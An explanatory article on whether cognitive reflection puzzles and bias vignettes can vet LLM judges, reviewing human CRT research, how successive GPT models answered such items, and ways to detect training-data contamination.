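# Cognitive reflection tests and bias vignettes as a check on AI judges

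## What are trap tests, and why give them to an AI judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce text of its own) that developers use to score or compare the outputs of other models. They use such judges because much of what language models write has no answer key for a simple script to check it against. For example, somebody has to read a summary to tell whether it is faithful or misleading. Human graders can do that, but they are slow and expensive, and comparing two models may require verdicts on thousands of answers.

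AI judges make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one has a reason to check it first. The direct check is to have experts grade a sample of the same answers and see how often the judge agrees with them, but this brings back some of the expense that the judge was meant to avoid. A cheaper proposal is to give the judge short questions that each suggest a quick wrong answer, which psychologists use to find out who stops to think. The reasoning is that a model that gives those wrong answers will probably also accept a plausible wrong answer when it grades somebody else's work.

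### What a judge does

The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the answer to be judged and instructions about what counts as good. In single-answer scoring, the judge reads one answer and returns a mark, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a pass or fail. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In both cases, the developer may add a reference answer, which is known to be correct. Grading without one is called reference-free judging.

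A reference answer makes judging much easier. Suppose the right answer to a question is 5 cents and the answer under review is 10 cents. A judge with the reference only has to notice that the numbers differ, but a judge without it has to work out whether 10 cents is right, and will probably approve it if it would have given the same answer. A tendency to make such errors would therefore mostly affect judging without a reference, which is common because developers often use a judge precisely because they have no reference.

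Developers use an AI judge's verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, compare two versions of a product before release and choose examples for a training set. They also use the verdicts as a reward signal, which trains a model to produce answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge favours fluent wrong answers, the model learns to write more of them.

### The puzzles and the vignettes

The best-known set of these questions is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to measure a person's ability or disposition to hold back the first answer that comes to mind. Each of its three questions has a lure, the specific wrong answer that its wording suggests.

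In the most famous item, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The lure is 10 cents. Write x for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two together give

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. The lure, or tempting wrong answer, is 10 cents. If the ball cost that much, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. For any total T and difference D, the cheaper object costs (T − D)/2 and the lure is T − D, twice the right answer. People who give the lure subtract D from T but don't halve the result.

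In the machines item, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes and all 100 work at the same time. The matching numbers in the question suggest the wrong answer, 100 minutes.

The remaining item concerns a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. On which day did it cover half the lake? Halving 48 gives the tempting wrong answer, day 24. Since the patch doubles daily, it covered half the lake on day 47, one day before it covered the whole lake.

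All three involve numbers, but semantic illusions don't have to. A semantic illusion is a question that hides a false assumption. The standard example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", even if they know the story well enough to know it was Noah. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, commissioned 50 new questions of this type, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, and tried them on both people and models. About 64% of the human responses accepted the false assumption. This matters for grading because users also ask chatbots questions with false premises, and a judge should mark down an answer that accepts them.

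CRT items, semantic illusions and trick riddles all count as trap items, since each has a lure. A bias vignette, by contrast, is a short decision scenario in two versions that differ only in a feature that should not matter. One such vignette could test for anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just read to influence their own estimate. Readers see a description of a second-hand piano and name a fair price. One version gives the piano's stock number as 310, the other as 9,400. The stock number has no bearing on the price, so if readers of the second version name higher prices on average, the number has anchored them. Because no single price is wrong and the error shows only in the difference between versions, a tester needs many responses to each version to score the vignette.

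Scoring is simpler for trap items and uses three categories rather than two: correct, intuitive and atypical. Hagendorff and colleagues illustrate them with a colony of bats that doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and ask when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days. The lure is 30 days, and a response that gives it counts as intuitive. Any other response is atypical, including other wrong numbers, evasions and replies that miss the point of the question. Separating the two kinds of error helps show whether a low score comes from falling into the trap or from failing to understand the question.

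### What the test measures in people

Over 26 months from January 2003, Frederick collected answers to the three items from 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. A third got none right, and even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring site, fewer than half got all three. The lures were the most common wrong answers. People who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, and he never saw the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier than those who solved it did. They guessed that 92% of other people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%.

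Psychologists liked the cognitive reflection test (CRT) because it was short yet predicted other kinds of decisions. In one study, 60% of people with a perfect score chose $3,800 next month over $3,400 this month, compared with 35% of those who scored zero. High scorers were also more willing to take gambles with a good expected return. CRT scores correlated only weakly with the study's overall indices of patience and risk-taking, between 0.08 and 0.22 in absolute value, but the CRT was the only measure compared that was related to all four indices. The other measures included college entrance tests.

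The more important work for checking a judge is by Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), who tested whether the CRT predicts performance on other reasoning tasks. They used a battery (a set of items scored together as one test) drawn from research on heuristics and biases, with problems on base rates, the gambler's fallacy and similar topics. People who did well on the CRT did better on the battery, even after the researchers accounted for measures of cognitive ability. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017) reports correlations between the two tests of 0.48 to 0.54 in three later samples, which is strong by the standards of the field.

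One deflationary explanation is that the CRT is largely a maths test. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, used the three scoring categories to separate reflection from calculation. They measured reflection as the share of a person's answers that avoided the lure, and calculation as the share of those remaining answers that were correct. Someone who gave two lures, two right answers and one other wrong answer on five items would score 3/5 for reflection and 2/3 for calculation. When they compared both scores with measures of good decision-making, including self-reported financial outcomes, numerical ability predicted those measures and reflection added no further predictive power.

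The best reply so far is *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by researchers who had been on opposite sides. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT-style items and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty that had no strong lure. The two scores correlated at 0.75, so the CRT certainly involves a lot of maths. But while the CRT predicted numeracy less well than the maths problems did, it was better at predicting everything else they measured, most clearly performance on trick questions with little or no maths. The researchers also told people which items they had missed and let them try again. The average rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, which is hard to reconcile with Frederick's view that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem is as good as solving it. The revised scores then behaved more like maths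 scores, as one would expect if they no longer reflected whether people check their answers unprompted. The researchers concede that their strongest claims depend on statistical corrections for unreliable measurement. Still, in people the CRT seems to measure both numeracy and something else.

Researchers also dispute whether familiarity with the three famous items raises scores. In Bialek and Pennycook's pooled data from nearly 2,500 people, those who reported having seen the items before got 55% of them right, against 34% for everyone else. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, argue that exposure causes little of this gap, because people who can solve the puzzles are also more likely to remember them. They tracked 14,053 online workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times, and found a gain of 0.024 items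 per exposure, where self-reports implied 0.829. On a repeat attempt, people missed 90% of the items they had missed the time before.

Evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with the CRT makes it a worse predictor. Bialek and Pennycook made 23 comparisons between experienced and inexperienced people and found no case where experience significantly weakened the CRT's correlation with another measure. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults four newly written items and a later four-item version of the CRT. Depending on the item, between 40% and 74% of participants had already seen the CRT questions. Scores on the new items predicted four of the five kinds of careful decision studied, while scores on the familiar items reliably predicted none. The new items were also harder, so their novelty may not fully explain the difference.

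### From a puzzle score to a grade

None of this research was about judges, and the step from a good CRT score to trust in a model's grading takes three further claims:

1. The score reflects reasoning and not recall of the questions.
2. The reasoning carries over to problems unlike the ones in the test.
3. The model uses that reasoning when it grades.

The argument needs all three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, conditional on the ones before it, should give all three together only about a 51% chance. If any claim is false, the judge may still be good, but its puzzle score is no reason to think so.

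The reassuring results about recall in people do not transfer well to language models. The online workers mostly got no feedback on their answers, whereas a language model's training text may have included the puzzles with their solutions (in 2018 there were already more than 300 YouTube videos explaining the bat-and-ball problem). Meyer, Zhou and Frederick also argue that looking up the answer does little harm to the test, because a person who doubts their first response, searches for the solution, sits through the explanation and remembers it has shown much the same trait that the test is meant to measure. This argument does not apply to a model, because its developers collected the training text, and a solved puzzle in that text is no sign of doubt or persistence in the model.

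Whether the reasoning carries over to other problems is an empirical question for models, as it is for people. Even among people, the CRT has a correlation of about 0.5 with a battery of other reasoning problems, which leaves roughly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in the same way across language models. The numeracy objection is more serious here, because a model that turns every word problem into an equation would pass the CRT without any general habit of checking, and the equations would be of little help with a misleading summary.

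The remaining claim, that the model uses its reasoning when it grades, is easy to overlook because solving and grading seem similar. A solver starts from the question alone. A judge also starts with somebody's finished answer, often with a confident explanation attached, and may have instructions about tone and format. The judge does not have to think of the lure, because it is already on the page with an argument in its favour. People also fail to use abilities they have. In the study by Meyer, Attali and colleagues, respondents corrected an average of 1.2 errors once they knew which answers were wrong. They had been able to solve those items but had not done so, and a judge at work is not told which of its verdicts are wrong.

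## How did earlier models answer, and when did the intuitive errors stop?

In 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three of Frederick's CRT items. About a year later, its successor GPT-4 solved nearly all of a much larger set of similar problems and never gave the intuitive wrong answer. The change came quite suddenly, with the first ChatGPT models.

### GPT-3 on the classic problems

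In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 12 problems from well-known psychology experiments, including the three CRT items in their original wording. They used Davinci, the most powerful of the four versions then available, and set it to return its most probable answer. It got six problems right and made the mistake people usually make on the other six.

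Three of those mistakes were the CRT lures. Another was on the Linda problem, in which the respondent reads about an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear protests, then judges whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. GPT-3 chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 also answered that a large and a small hospital would record about the same number of days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. The small hospital should record more, because the share of boys varies more in small samples.

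GPT-3 did better than most people on the cab problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as blue. People tend to neglect how rare blue cabs are. The probability that the cab really was blue is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41,

and GPT-3 answered 0.4. It also solved Wason's card task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The question is which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

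GPT-3 did not repeat these successes when Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly. They asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city where every cab is green or blue, and GPT-3 answered 20%. When they listed the same four cards in a different order, it chose A and K. They also rewrote the bat-and-ball problem so that the bat cost $1.00 more than *the bat*, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still priced the ball at 10 cents. It apparently responded to the general look of the puzzle rather than the relation between the prices.

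Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 had met many of these problems in training, so memory may have helped with the six it got right. Memory is a less natural explanation for the CRT answers, because a model that recalled the published solution would have answered 5 cents. (Published discussions mention the lure too, so it could have picked up the wrong number.)

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that GPT-3 was not unreflective on every task. In this game, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise, and on arrival the player trades with an alien for treasure or junk. Suppose the ship for planet X lands on planet Y instead, and the trade there brings treasure. A player who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while a player who keeps track of the routes will switch to the ship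 that usually goes to Y. Over 200 simulated games, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure on the less likely planet. Binz and Schulz note that this behaviour looks like planning and is at odds with GPT-3's answers on the CRT. The result covers only one model and one game, but it is early evidence that a language model with a low CRT score will not necessarily fail at other tasks that reward deliberation.

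### From nonsense to lures to correct answers

Three famous items are too few for meaningful statistics, so Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 new ones, 50 for each of the three CRT patterns, alongside their 50 semantic illusions. They generated the bat-and-ball and machine items automatically, which made some prices unrealistic (in one item, a pear costs $100 more than a fridge). Freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the rest. The researchers ran ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scored every answer by hand. They also recruited 500 people online, gave each of them one item of each kind, and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help.

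The figures in the table come from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. Two of the same researchers, Hagendorff and Fabi, also wrote a 2023 preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, which used a different set of items and reports somewhat different percentages.

| | CRT: correct | CRT: lure | CRT: atypical | Semantic illusions: correct |
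|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2XL | 3% | 3% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 26% |

The oldest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1's answer to how many days bats would take to half fill a cave was "a lot". The smaller versions of GPT-3 usually got items right by luck. All but one of the correct answers from curie and the smaller babbage were on machine items, which a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often in the question. A test that scored answers only as right or wrong would have ranked curie above davinci-003, although davinci-003 plainly understood the questions better.

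The next models, the davinci versions of GPT-3, gave the intuitive wrong answer on 70% to 90% of CRT items, compared with 55% for people. Davinci-003 gave it on all 50 bat-and-ball items. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly avoided it.

Models from developers other than OpenAI also reached the middle phase. Hagendorff and Fabi tested BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion. On CRT items and semantic illusions combined, BLOOM gave the lure 56% of the time and LLaMA 63%. LLaMA was about a twenty-fifth of BLOOM's size, so size alone does not determine when a model reaches this phase.

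Models also began giving lure answers earlier on verbal items than on numerical ones. In Hagendorff and Fabi's data, curie accepted the false assumption in 84% of the semantic illusions but gave the lure on only about 17% of CRT items. Some of curie's 84% may reflect missing knowledge, since a model can't detect that a question puts a church in the wrong city without information about where the church is. Hagendorff and colleagues controlled for this in their own study. One of their questions asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model answered Gaudí, they reset it and asked where the church was, and they counted the first answer as a lure only if the second was Barcelona. Even with this check, davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of the questions.

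Sinayev and Peters distinguish reflection (avoiding the lure) from calculation (finding the right answer once the lure is avoided). Applied to the CRT columns of the table, this distinction gives people 45% for reflection and 84% for calculation. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 85% and 69%, so it was much better than people at avoiding the lure but worse at then finding the right answer. Davinci-003 gets only 20% and 25%.

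The three CRT patterns also differed in how hard they were for people and models. ChatGPT-3.5 solved all the bat-and-ball items, 56% of the lily-pad items and 24% of the machine items. All its intuitive errors were on the machine items, and its lily-pad errors were all other miscalculations. People did best on the lily-pad items, solving 48%, compared with 35% of the bat-and-ball items and 31% of the machine items. Two models with the same total CRT score may therefore have quite different weaknesses.

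### What writing out the reasoning changed

Davinci-003 replied to CRT items in a few words, whereas 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies and 85% of GPT-4's included a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Writing out the reasoning should help because a language model produces text roughly one word at a time, with a single pass through its network for each word. A model that answers "30 days" straight away has had almost no room for intermediate steps, but if it writes an equation first, it can use that equation when it produces the next words.

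Hagendorff and colleagues tested how much written reasoning mattered by making the older model write out its reasoning and stopping the newer ones from doing so. For davinci-003, they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each item. They asked the ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each pattern.

| | Bat and ball | Machines | Lily pads |
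|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003, as normal | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as normal | 100% | 24% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, short answers only | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| GPT-4, as normal | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-4, short answers only | 84% | 80% | 100% |

The algebra prompt cut davinci-003's intuitive wrong answers from 80% to 29%. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but its atypical answers (other kinds of mistake) rose more, from 15% to 43%. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that weak mathematics is unlikely to explain the intuitive answers, partly because two of the three types also take some arithmetic (30 days is half of 60). Their argument is right but incomplete. Even when davinci-003 attempted the algebra on bat-and-ball items, it got fewer than half of them right, so it seems to have been short of both reflection and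 mathematical skill.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 88% (the paper gives its normal score as 95% in some places and 96% in others), and its intuitive errors rose from none to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's total did not change significantly, because a large drop on bat-and-ball items offset a large gain on lily-pad items. It probably did worse on lily-pad items with written reasoning because it kept making mistakes in long calculations, although the answer requires only subtracting one day. Hagendorff and Fabi saw similar failed calculations in their own set of lily-pad items.

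GPT-4's 10% is probably the most relevant of these numbers for someone choosing a judge. A judge asked for a score without an explanation is in much the same position as a model that must answer in two words. A puzzle score earned with written reasoning may therefore overstate how well the model would do as such a judge.

The ChatGPT models could solve most items without written steps, so something besides their style of answering must have changed. Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that it was size, because OpenAI had described ChatGPT-3.5 as a version of davinci-003 with further training for chat. They suggest two other explanations. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. OpenAI had already used this on davinci-002, but it used a more elaborate version for ChatGPT. The other is that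 the newer models had seen enough CRT-like problems in training to answer them from familiarity, as davinci-003 began to do when the researchers put solved examples in its prompt. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the ChatGPT models' equally sharp improvement on the semantic illusions, which share no formula. OpenAI disclosed too little about its training for outsiders to settle the question.

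### Why GPT-3 gave the lure

Hagendorff and Fabi looked for the wording that triggered the errors. When they removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball items, davinci-003 went from 0% correct to 100%. It scored 86% on machine items changed so that only one number differed from the others, and 98% on lily-pad items that no longer mentioned doubling.

These recoveries are less impressive than they look because the new wording also changed the right answers. In one of the original items, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, and the lure is $160. In the new version, the processor costs $40, so the cooker costs $160. The old lure is now the correct answer, as it is in the examples for the other two patterns. A model that always subtracted the smaller number from the larger would score 0% on the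 original bat-and-ball items and 100% on the new ones, as davinci-003 did.

The experiment therefore shows that davinci-003 could do the easy sum, but not that it could have solved the original problem with less distracting wording. The result fits well with Binz and Schulz's impossible bat, where GPT-3 gave the difference between the two numbers whether the bat cost $1.00 more than the ball or $1.00 more than itself. Likewise, davinci-003 gave the difference whether or not the problem included the words "more than". The simplest explanation is that these models answered an easier question that used the same numbers. Psychologists explain human errors on the bat-and-ball problem in much the same way.

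Semantic illusions have no such numerical shortcut. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that people seldom challenge a question when they reply to it, so a model sees few examples of this in training and answers as if the question were sound. The model often had the knowledge it needed. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to think carefully and check each question for invalid assumptions, its correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. They also point out that letting a small slip pass can be polite in conversation. Someone who asks for the architect of the Eiffel Tower in Marseille probably just wants a name, but a judge should still catch the error.

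The multiple-choice version is the closest these experiments come to grading. Hagendorff and Fabi gave davinci-003 the right answer, the lure and a third option, and averaged the results over every order of the options because GPT-3 tends to favour the last one. On CRT items, it chose the lure 72.7% of the time and the right answer only 11.7% of the time, up from 5.3% when it had to produce its own answer. That gain came entirely from the bat-and-ball items. A model of that generation would therefore usually have chosen the lure even with the correct answer beside it, which is a problem for anyone who used one to compare two answers without a reference.

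### An independent test, and the newest models

Yax, Anlló and Palminteri found the same three phases when they gave new versions of the CRT and the Linda problem to people and to OpenAI models through the same interface. In a post about the study, *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, they describe older models that gave no sensible answers, intermediate ones that made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4, which outperformed people. They say the latest models always favoured the correct answer, which is a stronger claim than Hagendorff and colleagues make, because ChatGPT-3.5 gave a fair number of lures on Hagendorff's machine items. In both studies, the hardest questions for people were not always the hardest for models. Yax and his co-authors also retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later and found that performance had changed, not always for the better. OpenAI often updates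 its models without telling researchers, so a puzzle score may not describe the version that a developer is using as a judge today.

Later models have also done well on a modified form of Wason's card task, the problem on which the order of the cards had changed GPT-3's answer. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports English-language scores of 100% for Google's Gemini, 98.3% for Anthropic's Claude and 84.9% for ChatGPT, compared with 19.0% for people. But in Russian ChatGPT scored 45.3%, slightly less than the Russian-speaking participants, so a good result in English may not hold for a judge that grades in another language.

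The most recent evidence is from *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The researchers repeated classic cognitive tests and write that the latest models no longer made the familiar errors, but they give no figures for this. They do give scores for famous probability paradoxes, which were almost perfect except on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The models did noticeably worse when the researchers disguised the same problems as new stories.

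## Did newer models pass because they had seen the questions?

Any model trained on web text was almost certainly trained on the bat-and-ball problem and its solution, so a correct answer to the original is weak evidence of reasoning. The same doubt may apply to newly written items, depending on what else was in the training text. A model can have "seen the questions" in three different senses.

### Three kinds of exposure

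In the narrowest kind of exposure, the training text contains the exact question and its answer, and the model reproduces the answer. In template exposure, which is broader, the training text contains questions of the same form with other objects and numbers, and the model learns a rule that works for that form. The broadest kind is general practice on word problems, equations and trick questions, which a model gets from textbooks and from developers who deliberately train it on maths.

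All three should raise scores on the famous items, but they predict different results on new ones.

| What the training text contained | Famous item | New wording, same template | New kind of trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | Correct | No gain | No gain |
| Items with the same template | Correct | Correct | No gain |
| General practice | More often correct | More often correct | More often correct |

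Most researchers who write new items test the case in the third column. A good score there rules out recall of the exact item, but distinguishing a learned template from general skill requires a new kind of trap.

Researchers define contamination differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, counts a model as contaminated if it has trained on the same kind of material as the test, even if its developers intended this. In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues distinguish contamination with the test questions themselves, which can turn a reasoning test into a memory test, from contamination with the task, where the model has trained on a benchmark's practice questions. In their example, a model that has seen three school maths questions may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may answer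 it from something like muscle memory.

People also get good at maths through practice, and a judge that grades correctly out of habit still grades correctly. How widely the habit applies matters when choosing a judge, because general practice might help a model check an unfamiliar argument, but a rule for answering the lily pad question will not.

### What new wording rules out

Hagendorff and Fabi wrote in their preprint that avoiding the original wording "prevents" contamination. This does keep a model from recalling the exact item, as long as it hasn't seen the new items either. But their items, and those in the larger study with Kosinski, follow the original templates so closely that one rule solves every item of a given type.

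Hagendorff and colleagues measured how quickly davinci-003, the last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT, could pick up such rules. Before each question, they put 0 to 49 other items of the same type in the prompt, with their correct solutions.

| Type of item | Rule that solves it | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Repeat the time given | 2% | 92% after 2 |
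| Lily pads | Total time minus one | 12% | 92% after 7 |
| Bat and ball | (Total − difference) / 2 | 0% | about 78% after 30 |

The model needed more examples for more complicated rules, as one would expect if it was learning the rules. If the examples had only made it more careful, all three types should have improved at a similar pace. Two solved items seem unlikely to have taught davinci-003 how machines work in parallel, though they may have prompted it to use something it already knew. In either case, its score on new questions went from almost nothing to 92% without any change to its parameters. Hagendorff and Fabi ran a similar experiment on their own items, including the semantic illusions. With 45 solved examples, davinci-003 got 77.5% right, statistically indistinguishable from ChatGPT's 79.5%.

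So new wording doesn't rule out that the models passed because they had seen the same template in training. The experiment doesn't show that this is why they passed, partly because examples in a prompt come immediately before the question, while examples in training text are scattered among a huge amount of other material.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, provide some of the missing evidence about training. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. By that definition, the machine items are more or less duplicates of one another. The researchers searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all of the later training data but only 1% of the much larger body of text used at the start.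 They still found duplicates of every problem in a set of basic programming exercises and of 76% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. Developers normally filter test questions out of their training data, mostly by matching strings of text, but no single filter the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

They then trained three small models on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Duplicates of each question made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate for the programming exercises. On the other half, which had no duplicates in the training set, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the same models trained without any duplicates.

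In a separate experiment with heavier exposure, scores rose by about 20 points on MuSR but did not change on a different set of detective puzzles. That looks like template learning, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles, so the unchanged score is only weak evidence that the gain did not transfer. The pattern also varied between tests. Duplicates barely helped with logic puzzles, while duplicates of the programming exercises also improved scores on a related programming test. None of these tests was the CRT, but its templates are much simpler than a MuSR story, so I would guess that they are easier to learn.

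Hagendorff and colleagues printed all 200 of their new items and posted the data online, and Hagendorff and Fabi printed another set, which had been public since 2022. Any model trained since then may have seen the exact questions, so a developer who downloads them today to test a judge can't treat them as new.

### The case for real improvement

In the preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi called it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on CRT items and semantic illusions, and thought it more likely that the company had trained them on step-by-step reasoning in general. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), the published version of the larger study, instead calls exposure to CRT-like tasks likely and acknowledges that some models may have solved the more schematic items "from memory". The researchers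 still attribute much of the improvement to written reasoning. They also expect any model that improves overall to improve on these tests, although the jump they saw was steeper than overall improvement would lead them to expect.

Semantic illusions are the best evidence that the improvement was more than template learning. Ten or more solved examples raised davinci-003's score on these questions from 18% to over 64%, although the questions share no formula. Every question in the set contained a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to reject the premise of any question that followed. But that can't explain why ChatGPT-3.5 caught most of the false assumptions with no examples in its prompt.

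ChatGPT-3.5's written solutions also suggest that it wasn't applying a shortcut. Asked when the doubling colony of bats had half filled its cave, it set the full colony at 2 to the power of 60, took logarithms and arrived at 59 days. The lily-pad rule only requires subtracting one. But ChatGPT-3.5 did much better on these items when it had to answer briefly, as we would expect if it used a shortcut. It may well have had both the general method and the rule.

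The order in which the items became easy is harder to interpret. ChatGPT-3.5 did best on the bat-and-ball items and worst on the machine items, although machine items have the simplest rule and davinci-003 needed only two examples to learn it. If all three templates had been equally common in ChatGPT-3.5's training text, it would probably have done best on the machine items. It may have learned general algebra, which helps most with the bat-and-ball items. But the bat-and-ball problem is also the most famous of the three, so the training text may have contained many more versions of it.

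ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably got better at this kind of problem. Familiar templates probably also raised their CRT scores, though nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how much.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model had seen the questions is to search its training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. The developers of most leading models don't release that data, so outside researchers have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

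One test is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. If the model restores the exact words, it has probably seen them before. The test requires only ordinary access, so it works on closed models. But a model can learn from a text without memorising it word for word, so a model that fails to complete the question may still have seen it.

*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) measures how well a model predicts the question itself. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word. After the first words of a famous text, such as the opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, the rest become almost certain, while the words of an unfamiliar paraphrase remain hard to predict. LogProber turns these probabilities into a score, and a score below 1 suggests that the model was trained on the text.

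The researchers tried the method on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using seven classic CRT items and seven new counterparts. The classic items averaged −0.40 and the new ones 2.64. When the researchers deliberately trained the model on the new items, their average fell from 2.98 to −0.83.

The same experiment also shows that LogProber can miss template exposure entirely. LLaMA had evidently memorized the classic items, and the new items share their templates, yet the new items received clean scores. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test LogProber on models trained on close variants of a question. In Hagendorff and Fabi's study, a LLaMA model of the same size gave mostly lures, so memorizing the famous questions does not guarantee a good score on new versions.

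LogProber can also miss training that raises a model's score. Yax and colleagues trained the model to produce the answers but not to predict the questions, as developers often do in the later stages of training. Its accuracy rose, but LogProber detected nothing. When they trained it on the questions alone, LogProber flagged the items although accuracy had not improved. The method needs the probabilities of the words in the question, which a closed model's developer may not provide.

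Another method is to ask the same question many times and treat near-identical replies as a sign of memorisation. But a capable model also answers easy questions consistently. Yax and colleagues give the example of a string that repeats 178, which most models will continue correctly without having seen it before. In their test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this method flagged the questions as contaminated whether or not they had trained the model on them. It would not work for the bat-and-ball question, because a strong model should answer 5 cents every time, whether or not it had seen the question before.

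Testers can also compare scores on old items and matched new ones. A drop on the new items suggests recall, provided they are no harder. Good matches are difficult to write. In one of the new LogProber items, a scarf and a hat cost €220 together and the scarf costs €210 more, so the hat costs €5. The answer to the original item is 5 cents, so a model that remembered only the number 5 would pass. Even with perfect matches, the comparison can detect only recall of exact items, because both versions share a template. It also stops working once somebody publishes the new items.

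The remaining method is perturbation, which means changing a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Swapping names and numbers again mainly tests for exact recall. A test for template exposure needs a change that makes the usual rule give the wrong answer, as in Binz and Schulz's impossible bat. This kind of change works on closed models and comes closest to testing what matters for a judge. But a model may also fail because the altered problem is harder, or because it treats the change as a typo and answers the original question. The tester therefore needs control questions that are equally odd but contain no trap.

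### Asking models to write the test

A model that has learned only a few templates should struggle to invent a CRT item that doesn't follow one of them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models this task, mainly to test whether models can correct their own mistakes. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which have all since been superseded.

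Each model had to supply four items in each of eight sessions. In four sessions it had to invent the items, and in the other four it had to find existing trick questions that were not already part of a CRT. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer and clear wording, and could not require advanced maths. Copies and superficial variations of published CRT items did not count. Three language models graded every item, and an item failed if any of them rejected it on any criterion.

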